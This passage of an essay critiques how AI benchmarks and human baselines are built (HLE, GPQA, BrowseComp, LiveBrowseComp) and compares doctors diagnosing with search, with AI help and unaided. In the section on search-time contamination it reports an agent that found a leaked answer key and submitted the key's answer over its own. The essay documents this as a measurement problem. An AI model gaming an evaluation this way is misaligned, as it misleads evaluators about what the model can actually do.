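Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries contributed to it. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that questions had to be "precise, unambiguous, solvable and non-searchable". Contributors could base them on original work, unpublished research or a non-trivial synthesis of published information.

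Before anyone reviewed a question, the organisers' system tested it on several leading models. If they answered correctly, the question was rejected. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that went on to review. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then suggested improvements, and in a second round the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

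The organisers required questions to be hard to answer by searching, but they did not test this on every submission, as they did the rule about models. Neither stage of the published procedure has a person try the questions with a search engine under timed conditions, as GPQA's procedure did. Reviewers could reject a question that looked easy to find, but a specialist's guess about what a search would turn up is weaker evidence than an actual attempt. The rewards also depended on the models. Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and only questions that the models had failed to answer went to human review.

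How hard a question is for a model differs from how hard it is to answer by searching. A model may fail on a question because of a gap in its training, even though the answer is on the first page of search results. It may also answer from memory a question that would take a person days to research. The filter removes questions that the model answers correctly, so it keeps the easily searched question and discards the one that is hard to search.

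The filter also makes the scores hard to compare with people's. Suppose a model and a specialist each know the answers to half the questions in a large pool, and which ones the model knows is unrelated to which ones the specialist knows. If the organisers keep only the questions that the model missed, the model scores zero on the finished test and the specialist still scores 50%. The selection produces the whole gap. The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design", but still describe them as evidence of a marked gap between models and the "expert human frontier". They report no score for people on the exam. At least one specialist, its author, can answer each question, but nobody wrote more than a small part of the test.

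In practice, models score a little above zero because they answer inconsistently. A model with a 5% chance of getting a question right on any attempt will usually fail the entry check, and will have the same 5% chance when it takes the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The organisers warn against reading much into small changes so close to zero. Passing the filter is also weak evidence that a question will be hard for later models. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, though its developers, unlike those of the earlier models, could have seen the published questions.

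Rejecting questions that models can answer also concentrates errors in the answer key. If 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models correctly answer 80 of the other 95, the filter removes those 80. All 5 flawed questions stay, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to 25%, and reviewers have to catch them. In GPQA, Rein and colleagues had some protection against this because they could see whether other experts independently reached the writer's answer. The HLE organisers relied on review before publication and asked the public for corrections afterwards.

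The exam's sample questions show all three difficulties. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, a number that an anatomist has presumably recorded somewhere. Another gives a verse of a psalm in Hebrew and asks which syllables are closed, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. A solver could find that research and still be unable to read it, let alone apply it. A third defines a random process on a network and asks for which families of networks it settles into a uniform pattern. Searching is unlikely to turn up the answer, but a good mathematician could work it out without looking anything up.

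The organisers also plotted accuracy against the amount of text that models generated while reasoning. Accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models write in, and then fell. Longer reasoning should make little difference to whether a model can recall a stored fact, so at least some of the questions seem to reward working out the answer. This is unsurprising, since 41% of the exam is mathematics.

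### Questions about invented worlds

Question writers can make sure that nobody already knows the answer by making up the facts. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built the artificial collection of pages described earlier by having GPT-5 invent four worlds with their own laws, companies and court cases, and write 15,476 articles about them for 77 fictional websites. Some of the sites are unreliable by design. One question asks for the maximum penalty under the Agent Accountability Act for using an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. There is no such law, but several articles in the collection give the figure as $2.5 million.

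To remove questions a model could answer anyway, Shah and Ozgur gave each one to GPT-5 four times without the articles and discarded it if the model was right at least twice. This threshold lets some guessable questions through. A question that GPT-5 guesses correctly a quarter of the time has a 74% chance of surviving, and one it guesses correctly half the time has a 31% chance. Guessable questions are most likely among those that ask for a comparison between two things, because these have few possible answers, while the risk is negligible for questions that ask for an exact penalty under an imaginary law.

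A second version of the test adds one false article at the top of the first page of search results. For the question about the penalty, the article claims that the true maximum is $8.7 million and that everyone else is repeating a figure from an early draft. It cites a review that doesn't exist. The accurate articles still appear just below it.

Shah and Ozgur gave people 50 questions from one of the worlds. They told participants that the world was fictional and that some articles might be plausible but false. They didn't say when the false article was present. People scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, while GPT-5 scored 65.1% and 18.2% on questions from all four worlds. The human sample is small, so if 98% means 49 of 50 correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. And 93% of 50 isn't a whole number, so either more than one person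 answered some questions or the figure isn't a simple count. Neither problem undermines Shah and Ozgur's point that the questions can be answered from the articles provided.

These questions are impossible to answer from memory but very easy for people to answer by searching, which makes them nearly the opposite of GPQA's. Without search, a person would score almost nothing except by lucky guesses, so search raises the human score by well over 90 points, compared with at most 9 on GPQA under the assumption above. Of the two tests, only GPQA is search-resistant. An invented world prevents people and models from relying on what they already know, but the writer can still make the searching as hard or as easy as she likes.

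GPT-5 mostly had difficulty choosing which sources to rely on. In some runs it read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the false figure. Of finding, understanding and deriving, this difficulty is perhaps closest to deriving, though it fits none of them neatly. GPT-5 had already opened a page that stated the correct figure plainly, but getting the right answer required comparing sources, because no single source could settle which to trust. Shah and Ozgur go further and state that no single document contains the complete answer to a question. Their own example seems to contradict this, since at least four articles each give the $2.5 million figure in full.

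### Whether GPQA tests retrieval or reasoning

Some critics argue that GPQA, which developers often present as a test of reasoning, measures how well a model retrieves information that search engines can't supply and has little to do with reasoning. They note that its creators tried to write questions that clever generalists can't solve. If reasoning were enough, they argue, a physicist with web access and half an hour should do well on the chemistry questions.

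People who catalogue or use the test also disagree about what it measures. Inspect Evals files it under "Knowledge". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares methods of spotting models' errors, and uses the test's Diamond subset as a measure of graduate-level scientific reasoning that resists surface-level retrieval.

The critics are right that general intelligence and a search engine weren't enough, and the corrected score of 12% leaves little doubt that the questions require training in the field. But that training covers methods as well as facts. A chemist learns which steps a reaction can go through and how to keep track of them, and a physicist can lack those methods as completely as the facts. Generalists also fail at research mathematics, but that doesn't make mathematics a matter of retrieval. The low score therefore doesn't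 show whether the questions are hard to look up, hard to understand or hard to work out.

The experts' mistakes are some evidence that the questions require reasoning as well as recall. If the questions only asked for stored facts, an expert who got one wrong would usually just not have known the answer. But about a quarter of the experts' disagreements with the question writers were clear mistakes, and correcting for these raises agreement from 65% to 74%. One physics question asks for the correct mathematical description of a noisy quantum state. A solver can either do the calculation or test each option against conditions that any valid description must meet. Both methods require knowing those conditions, but the solver still has to work out the answer rather than look it up. People also misremember facts, so these mistakes don't establish how much of the test is reasoning.

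For a model that answers without search, "retrieval" also means recalling the needed facts from its weights, which it then has to use. A high score could come from recalling many facts and reasoning a little, or from recalling the basics and reasoning well. The non-experts' results don't show which.

Comparing scores with and without time to reason would help, as it did for HLE, but GPQA is now too easy for this to show much among the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it "clearly saturated", meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. GPT-6 Astra's two highest-scoring settings on Artificial Analysis' list are 0.2 points apart, less than one question out of 198.

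A cleaner solution is to sort the questions into knowledge and reasoning before anyone takes the test. Artificial Analysis lists a revised version of HLE with 1,000 questions, half classed as knowledge and half as reasoning, so a model or a person could receive a separate score for each. If skilled non-experts took both halves with and without a search engine, comparing how much their scores improved on each half would show whether search helps mainly with knowledge questions.

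## How leaks, memorised answers and AI summaries weaken these tests

A question that is hard to look up when it is new can be easy to look up a year later. By then, someone may have posted the test online, developers may have trained new models on more recent text, and search engines may have started answering questions directly. These changes affect the scores of both people and models, but not equally.

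### Answers that search agents find online

Developers usually publish a benchmark so that others can run it, often on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets. A search agent may then find the test it is taking. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) is named for cases where a search returns material derived from the test that gives clues to the answer. In one of the paper's logs, an agent worked out its own answer to a question from HLE, then found a copy of the exam with its answer key and submitted the key's answer instead.

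Han and colleagues at Scale AI tested three search agents from Perplexity. On HLE, each agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the exam for about 3.4% of the questions. The rate was 2% to 4% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

On HLE, Perplexity's Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on questions for which it had found a copy, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the drop lowers the whole score by only half a point, because it affects just 3.4% of the questions. That is much smaller than most gaps between models and people, though it can change the order of the leading models.

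The count is rough. For HLE, a page counted as a leak if its address contained "huggingface" and the letters "hle". That rule would include a dataset about athletes, because the word "athletes" contains "hle", but would miss a blog post that quoted a question with its answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that matching addresses can't show whether an agent found the answers or only a description of the benchmark. The rates also depend on the product, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

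Han and colleagues also restricted the agents to pages from before each test's release. On HLE and SimpleQA, the agents then scored lower than with unrestricted search, but well above their scores without search. Much of the useful material was therefore already online when the tests came out. Some of the later pages probably contained leaked answers, while others may have been ordinary new research.

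The agents' GPQA scores barely changed across these conditions, even without search. GPQA's non-experts probably also gained little from the web, but unlike them, the agents could already answer most of the questions.

Answers are hard to keep off the web. Users have to request access to GPQA and HLE on Hugging Face, but some who got it uploaded open copies. Benchmark developers also insert a canary string, a unique line of text that helps AI companies find the dataset and leave it out of training, but some uploaders removed it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, detected 47% of the questions it sampled from the TruthfulQA benchmark somewhere online, though an agent might not find them and the answers might not appear alongside.

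A more practical approach is to inspect the agent's logs, block the pages that revealed answers and rerun the affected questions. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* describes doing this for BrowseComp. An improved check found 11 questions that a system of several Claude agents had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the system still got 8 of them right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, or three questions in 1,266.

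People with a search engine can find a leaked answer key, just as AI agents can. GPQA's non-experts couldn't, because they tried the questions before they were published. A researcher who repeated their trial today would have to block the same pages for people as for agents, or leaked answers could raise the human score even if people were no better at searching.

### Answers that models already know

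Blocking pages doesn't help if the model knows the answer before it searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested six models on the BrowseComp questions without any tools. MiniMax M2.5, an open-source model, solved 44.5% of them.

MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5%, but it had four attempts at each question and got credit if any of them was right. The instructions also told it to make its best guess when uncertain. Its accuracy on a single attempt could have been as low as 11% (44.5 divided by 4), if it got each credited question right only once. The 44.5% therefore isn't comparable with the score of a person who answers each question once.

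Scores with search are harder to interpret when models can answer some of the questions without it. Under the same four-attempt rule, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% with search and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-source model, solved 69.8%. Without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%, so search added 49 points to its score and 29 to MiniMax M2.5's. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that the two were about equally good at searching.

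BrowseComp is especially vulnerable to recalled answers because a model that immediately thinks of the right answer needs to search only to confirm it. Fan and colleagues stress that a model can do this without having seen the question. But BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so some answers may also have come from the test itself, and a closed-book score can't show which ones did.

Fan and colleagues next let the models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. MiniMax M2.5's score fell to 8.0%, and the average for the six models fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it.

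They conclude that the agents mostly guess from memory, use search to confirm the guess, and lose direction when they find no confirmation. The agents' logs also show that in more than half of the queries, the key information came from the model's own reasoning and not from a retrieved page. When an agent did retrieve a document that supported the answer, it used the document less than a third of the time.

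The difference in instructions may explain part of the fall. The closed-book instructions told the models to guess, while the default search instructions told them to cross-check information against credible sources. A model following the search instructions has some reason to drop an answer it can't confirm. A careful person who half-remembered a name, searched for an hour and found only pages that pointed to other answers might drop it too. The 8.0% is good evidence that these agents don't reliably keep a correct answer when a search fails, but it doesn't measure how well they search, since there was nothing for them to find.

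What a model already knows should count when BrowseComp is used to compare how many questions models and people can answer with search. But that knowledge can make the test unfair to people if the claim is that the model is better at finding things, because the model may answer from memory instead of searching.

### Questions about the previous 90 days

Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp to measure searching alone. Each of its 335 questions depends on a fact from the 90 days before they built the test. They took recent events from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, and discarded the most prominent ones. One question requires the title of a film made by two production companies, one of them named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every budget starts from zero. The answer is an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026.

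Reviewers searched for older pages with the same facts and dropped a question if they found substitutes for all the recent pages. Three people also tried to solve each question, and Fan and colleagues excluded it if any of them succeeded within half an hour.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models tested averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts. Each had scored 14 to 36 points higher on BrowseComp. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but beat five of the others on the new test.

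A separate group of people tried questions from both tests using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. Unlike the models, they did about equally well on both:

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| People with web search | 30% | 31% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

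The best model's lead over people shrinks from 47 points to 12, and three of the 11 models score slightly below people. On BrowseComp, all 11 had beaten people by more than 20 points. Most of the models' apparent advantage over people with search access seems to have come from what the models already knew.

The human scores still don't show the best that people can do. The annotators were paid by the hour, whereas GPQA's non-experts earned a bonus for correct answers. Fan and colleagues had also removed every question that someone solved within half an hour, which lowered the human score much as HLE's entry check lowered the models' scores.

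All the models used the same search service, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that another might have given different results. If the one they used covered recent pages worse than the search engines people used, some of the models' drop came from the tool rather than from losing the advantage of memory.

The remedy is also temporary, because later models will have trained on text from the spring of 2026 and the questions are available on Hugging Face. Keeping the test useful requires new questions every few months, which is expensive because people have to write and check each one.

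### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, so a participant who has agreed to use only a search engine may read a model's answer without opening a chatbot. Her score then shifts from S, the score of a person with search alone, towards T, the score of someone who may also use a model.

AI summaries in search results could raise human scores considerably. If people score 40% using ordinary results, and everyone copies a summary that appears on half the questions and is right 80% of the time, their score rises to 60%. A model that scores 90% then leads them by 30 points instead of 50. On questions that the summarising model also tends to get wrong, copying could lower the human score instead.

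*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) gives some reason to think that people don't ignore AI summaries. The experiment used mock search results about four disputed health topics, including raw milk and water fluoridation, and the summaries influenced participants' attitudes, as the title indicates. But attitudes are different from answers to factual questions, so the experiment doesn't establish how often people taking a knowledge test would copy a summary.

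*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, warns about the same problem in comparison groups that may use the internet but not AI. It adds that ordinary web pages increasingly contain AI-written text. It suggests barring certain search engines or websites, and notes that Anthropic has described a comparison group as having "2023 level online resources". Such a cut-off excludes most AI text, but if researchers enforce it strictly, it also excludes every paper published since. This puts people at a disadvantage against a model trained on later material.

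The usual safeguard is to ban chatbots, as K-BrowseComp and Epoch AI's mathematics contest did. But a ban on ChatGPT doesn't clearly cover an AI summary that appears unrequested in search results. It is also unclear whether Fan and colleagues' rule of "only web search" allows these summaries. Fan and colleagues also required the people who checked the difficulty of their questions to record every page they visited, which helps show how they reached an answer. But a participant who read the answer at the top of the results page might have no visit to record.

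A supervised session on a computer that blocks AI summaries would be much more reliable, though it costs more and limits who can take part. Shah and Ozgur avoided the problem by giving people their own search tool for an invented collection of pages. In its study of diagnosis, Microsoft barred doctors from searching, which kept summaries out but meant the study measured only how doctors performed unaided.

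Online studies are harder to police because the researcher can't see who or what is answering. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), a study of which tasks people would give to human or AI workers, used a hidden checkbox to deter AI agents and deliberately strict quality checks. It kept 200 participants and excluded 107 who failed the checks. People also fail such checks through inattention, so the number excluded isn't an estimate of how many used AI.

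Researchers know little about how often participants break these bans. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that people may also break the rules out of carelessness or because nobody explained them clearly. If nobody supervised the participants, a human score labelled "no AI" means only that they were told not to use AI.

### Errors in the answer key

A score is only as good as the answer key. If a fraction e of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, and nobody matches a wrong answer by luck, then

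measured score = true score × (1 − e)

If 20% of the answers in the key are wrong (e = 20%), an expert who can answer 90% of the questions scores 72%, and a model that can answer all of them scores 80%. The model's real lead of 10 points shrinks to 8. But if the key has leaked to the model, it can score 100%, for an apparent lead of 28 points. Errors in the key therefore make leaks more damaging.

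Errors in the answer key also penalise good research. Someone who shares the question writer's misconception gets the mark, but can lose it by searching and finding a paper that corrects the misconception.

Wrong official answers may be common on HLE. FutureHouse, the organisation behind PaperQA2, audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions using a version of that agent and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. The organisers later did their own check and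 estimated an error rate of 18% for a health-focused subset.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, passing 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 answers were wrong. One wrong answer concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. The question asked what happens when the same model does both jobs. The answer key gave an acceptance rate below 100%, but in theory the model accepts everything it drafted.

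The corrections raised most models' scores by 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points across all the text-only questions and 38 on those where the question or answer had changed, which implies that about a quarter of these text-only questions changed. Some of the gain may be artificial, because Zhai and colleagues used several leading models to check answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but the new answer key may still favour the answers models tend to give.

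Audits of this kind usually start with questions on which strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this approach on medical questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor and a second reviewer assigned to defend the key. On 94 questions, all twelve models tested had failed and at least eight had given the same answer. The reviewer upheld the auditor's objection to 59 of these, or 63%. Where the leading models disagreed among themselves, the figure was 13%. Questions that every model misses seem especially likely to be flawed, which is a problem for a test like HLE that selected for them. But the audit relied on models throughout, and an auditor may share the other models' misconceptions.

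GPQA's Diamond subset is probably much cleaner, because other experts independently tried each question. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method from exam design to look for questions where stronger models agree on an answer that differs from the key. It flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. These are only suspected errors, since a well-written wrong option could produce the same pattern.

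GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Diamond, as measured by Artificial Analysis, so it disagreed with the key on only about 7 of 198 questions. This does not show that the other questions and their answers are free of errors. A solver can sometimes work out what a faulty question was meant to ask. The physics question about a noisy quantum state contains mistakes, for example, but a physicist who looked at it later could still tell that the key's answer was right. A model that had seen the key in training could also reproduce its errors, so its high score would not be evidence that the key is right.

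## Doctors diagnosing with and without search

Most of the tests described so far show how people do with a search engine or without one, but not both, so we can only guess how much search helps. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. They had doctors diagnose difficult cases from memory and then try the same cases again with help. For some cases the doctors could use a search engine and the usual medical references, and for others they could use AMIE, a language model that Google had trained further on medical questions and conversations.

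### The Google study

The cases came from a long-running series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each report contains a real patient's history and first test results, an expert's reasoning towards a diagnosis, and finally the true diagnosis. The cases are teaching puzzles with enough clues for a specialist to solve them, and they are much harder than the cases a doctor sees on a typical day. McDuff and colleagues took 302 of them, published between 2013 and 2023, and removed the expert's discussion and the true diagnosis.

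Twenty American doctors took part. All were certified in internal medicine (general medicine for adults), and their median experience was nine years. McDuff and colleagues put them into ten pairs and gave each pair about 30 cases. Both doctors in a pair read every case, and a random draw decided which one got search for that case and which got AMIE.

Each doctor first wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses, without any books or tools. The doctor then wrote a second list with the assigned help. AMIE also produced its own list of ten diagnoses for every case. A specialist in the relevant field, who didn't know who or what had written each list, checked whether it included the true diagnosis.

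| | True diagnosis in the top ten | True diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided (both groups) | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors after searching | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors after using AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE on its own did better than the doctors did with or without help, even though they could see the images and tables in each case and AMIE received only text. As an aid, it helped doctors get the true diagnosis onto the list more often than search did. They put that diagnosis first about as often with AMIE as with search.

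### Working out the search gain

Subtracting the first row of the table from the second suggests that search added 10.9 points to the doctors' top-ten score. That is too much, because the 33.6% averages the first lists of both groups, and the search group happened to start higher, at 36.1%. In numbers of cases, 109 of its 302 first lists contained the true diagnosis. Searching added the diagnosis in 37 cases and lost it in 12, a net improvement of 25:

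search gain = (37 − 12) / 302 ≈ 8.3 points

share of the gap closed = 8.3 / (59.1 − 36.1) ≈ 36%

With the pooled starting score, the share would have been 43%. If the cases are independent, the corrected gain has a 95% margin of error of a little over 4 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 4 to 13 points. The margin would be wider if some of the doctors were much better at searching than others.

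By the same arithmetic, AMIE looks more useful as an aid than it does in the table. In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the true diagnosis and 11 lost it, a rise of 20.5 points from 31.1%. The AMIE group finished 7 points above the search group but improved by 12 points more. It started lower by chance, and a group that starts lower has more to gain, so AMIE's real advantage over search probably lies between those two figures.

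Search seems to have closed more of the gap when only the first-ranked diagnosis counts. The score rose from 15.9% to 24.3%, which is 63% of the way to AMIE's 29.2%. The true share is probably smaller, because the pooled starting score is probably too low for the search group here as well. How close a doctor with search comes to AMIE therefore depends on whether the doctor has to rank the correct disease first or only include it in the list.

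### How the doctors searched

The doctors spent an average of 7.2 minutes on the second list when they had search, and 7.3 minutes when they had AMIE. They used UpToDate, an online medical reference, in 34% of the search tasks, Google in 30% and PubMed, an index of medical papers, in 22%. They were paid market rates, with no bonus for being right, whereas GPQA's non-experts had a bonus and much more time. The 8.3-point gain came from a few minutes of ordinary searching, and a doctor who had more time and was worried about a patient might gain more.

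Some of the doctors said in interviews that search became difficult when they didn't know how to start or how to narrow the query. This problem is common in diagnosis, where a doctor may have eight symptoms to explain and no suspected disease, such as lupus, to look up. AMIE's interface already contained the case and suggested a first question, so doctors using it didn't have to think of a query.

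The design may have made search look less helpful than it is. Doctors tended to stick to the diagnoses on their first list, and McDuff and colleagues suspect that asking for two lists strengthened this tendency. Doctors who could search from the beginning might have been more open to what they found.

Other features of the design could have inflated the gain. No group reread the cases without help, so some of the 37 new diagnoses may have come from the second reading rather than the search. The lists also grew from a median of six entries to seven, which gave doctors another chance to include the right diagnosis. A few doctors may have found the published case, but this can't have happened often, or they would have scored far above 44%.

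The results also vary by specialty, but there are too few cases to show where search helps most. In internal medicine, the doctors' own field, the top-ten score rose from 34.6% to 47.8% after searching. Outside their field, it rose by almost 11 points in paediatrics but only 5 in neurology. The small gain in neurology would make sense if people need training in a field to search it well, but that wouldn't explain the larger gain in paediatrics. With only 42 neurology cases and 33 in paediatrics, different results for a few patients would change the pattern.

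### How the gap grows with better models

Some of the cases may have been in AMIE's training data. On the few dozen whose text didn't overlap with that data, AMIE's top ten diagnoses included the correct one 55.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% for doctors who had searched. Its lead was about 9 points on these cases and nearly 15 on the full set. Memorised text may explain part of AMIE's advantage, but with so few cases, the drop in its lead could also be due to chance.

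Later models have performed much better than AMIE. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on 377 cases from the same series. o3 included the true diagnosis in its top ten in 84% of cases and ranked it first in 60%. The human baseline was the doctors from McDuff and colleagues' study, who had scored 45% and 24% after searching.

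If o3 had scored 84% on McDuff and colleagues' cases, the doctors' search gain would still be 8.3 points, but it would close only 17% of the gap instead of 36%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of cases overlap but aren't identical, and a language model marked o3's lists, whereas specialists marked the doctors'. Buckley and colleagues checked the automatic marker against physicians' judgements and found it was right 86% of the time. Its errors could shift o3's score by several points but are unlikely to account for a 39-point lead.

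Buckley and colleagues also measured how much search helps a model with a task other than diagnosis, finding the right source for a medical claim. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini had the source among its ten suggestions 25% of the time from memory and 47% of the time when it could search a database of abstracts. So a model that diagnoses far better than doctors using search can still gain a lot from search itself, at least when finding the source of a claim.

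### The Microsoft study

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Microsoft's Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) also used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but they did not let doctors search. They turned 304 cases into simulated consultations. The doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives only the findings the doctor asks for. If the published case doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "Not Available" in early trials had revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Each test also adds to an estimated bill.

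Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Each doctor attempted an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each case. On average they got 19.9% right, and the best doctor got 41%.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to needless expense, and one checks the others for consistency. Running on o3, the panel was right in 79.9% of cases at an average cost of about $2,400, compared with $2,963 for the doctors. A version that combined several panels reached 85.5% at about $7,200.

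Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which scored 78.6% without the panel but at a cost of $7,850. The panel mostly saved money. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 ordered expensive scans and wrongly diagnosed antibiotic poisoning, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked early on whether the patient had swallowed sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

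### Why Microsoft's doctors couldn't search

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Their main reason was that the original cases are online, so a doctor could have looked up the answer. They also worried that the AI summaries on some search pages would give hints, and they wanted to measure what the doctors could do by themselves.

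The study barred the doctors from every reference so that they couldn't find the answers. That is a good reason to bar the journal that contained the answers, but not textbooks. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that practising doctors are free to search, read textbooks, ask colleagues or consult a language model, and that generalists would refer many of these patients to a specialist. They call their human score a "first-order approximation". They also point out that none of the simulated patients was healthy, so the study can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there.

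Neither the doctors nor the system could search, so the study is weak evidence that a patient would do better with the system than with a doctor who can look things up.

International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that a peer-reviewed version has since appeared, and the doctors' score may be higher in it than in the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper described the system as four times as accurate as the doctors. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, calls it "more than twice as accurate", and WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the system's score as 83%. If both figures come from the same comparison, and "more than twice" means less than three times, the doctors scored between about 28% and 41%. Different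 doctors, different cases or a looser rule on searching could each explain such a rise, but only the looser rule would be evidence of how much search helps.

### Why the two results can't be added together

Microsoft's study did not test doctors with search. Its doctors scored 19.9% without it, and adding the 8.3-point gain from search in Google's study would give about 28%, but that gain may not carry over to Microsoft's study.

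One problem is that the 8.3 points measure how much more often the true diagnosis appeared anywhere on a list of up to ten, while Microsoft's doctors had to give one answer. Google's specialists marked answers by looking for the true diagnosis itself, but Microsoft used a language model that also accepted answers with a minor omission if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same.

The doctors in the two studies also started with different information. In the Google study, they had the history and the first test results before they wrote anything. Microsoft's doctors had to discover most of the facts, and a doctor who never orders the crucial biopsy can't search for what it shows. Search might have been less useful to them for that reason, or more useful because they could have looked up which test to order.

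Even with identical tests, a gain in points doesn't carry over from one group to another, because people who miss more cases have more to gain. Searching rescued 37 of the 193 cases that Google's doctors had missed, or 19%, and spoiled 12 of the 109 they had got right, or 11%. If search had the same effects on Microsoft's doctors, their score would be

19.9% × 0.89 + 80.1% × 0.19 ≈ 33%

The same data therefore give 28% or 33% depending on what one assumes stays constant, and no experiment supports either assumption.

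The effect of search also varies with the cases and the people. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students* (2025), 48 students at Chiba University in Japan diagnosed cases with and without Google. They got 63.6% right without it and 76.2% with it. This net gain of 12.6 points equals more than a third of the share they missed without search, compared with a net 13% for the doctors in the Google study. The students' cases were evidently easier, and a disease that a typical student half remembers is probably also easier to find online. The students' confidence also rose with search, from 4.9 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale.

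Still, search is unlikely to have reversed Microsoft's result. To match the system's 85.5%, the doctors would have needed to gain about 66 points, eight times what search added in the Google study. The ban on search therefore casts much more doubt on the size of the system's lead than on whether it had one. A doctor could have closed the gap by finding the published case, but that would show only that the answer was online.

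### One doctor or a hospital team

Nori and colleagues also question their own baseline. They say it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of these cases, and ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with teams of generalists and specialists. In practice, doctors divide the work. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. A generalist who fails to name the cancer in the simulation may have done everything her job requires.

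The team is the better comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system, because the hospital already has a team. One doctor is the right comparison for judging whether the model knows more than any person, and the result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system knows more about cancer than an oncologist.

Buckley and colleagues came closer to comparing a language model with specialists. They built CaBot, a system based on o3 that can search medical abstracts, and had it write a discussion of each case in the style of the journal's invited experts. Five doctors then read CaBot's discussion and the expert's side by side, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the human author in only 16 of 62 attempts and rated CaBot's work more highly on average. But they were judging the quality of the reasoning, citations and writing, so their ratings can't show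 whether CaBot or the experts got the diagnosis right more often.

### Trials in which doctors had their usual references

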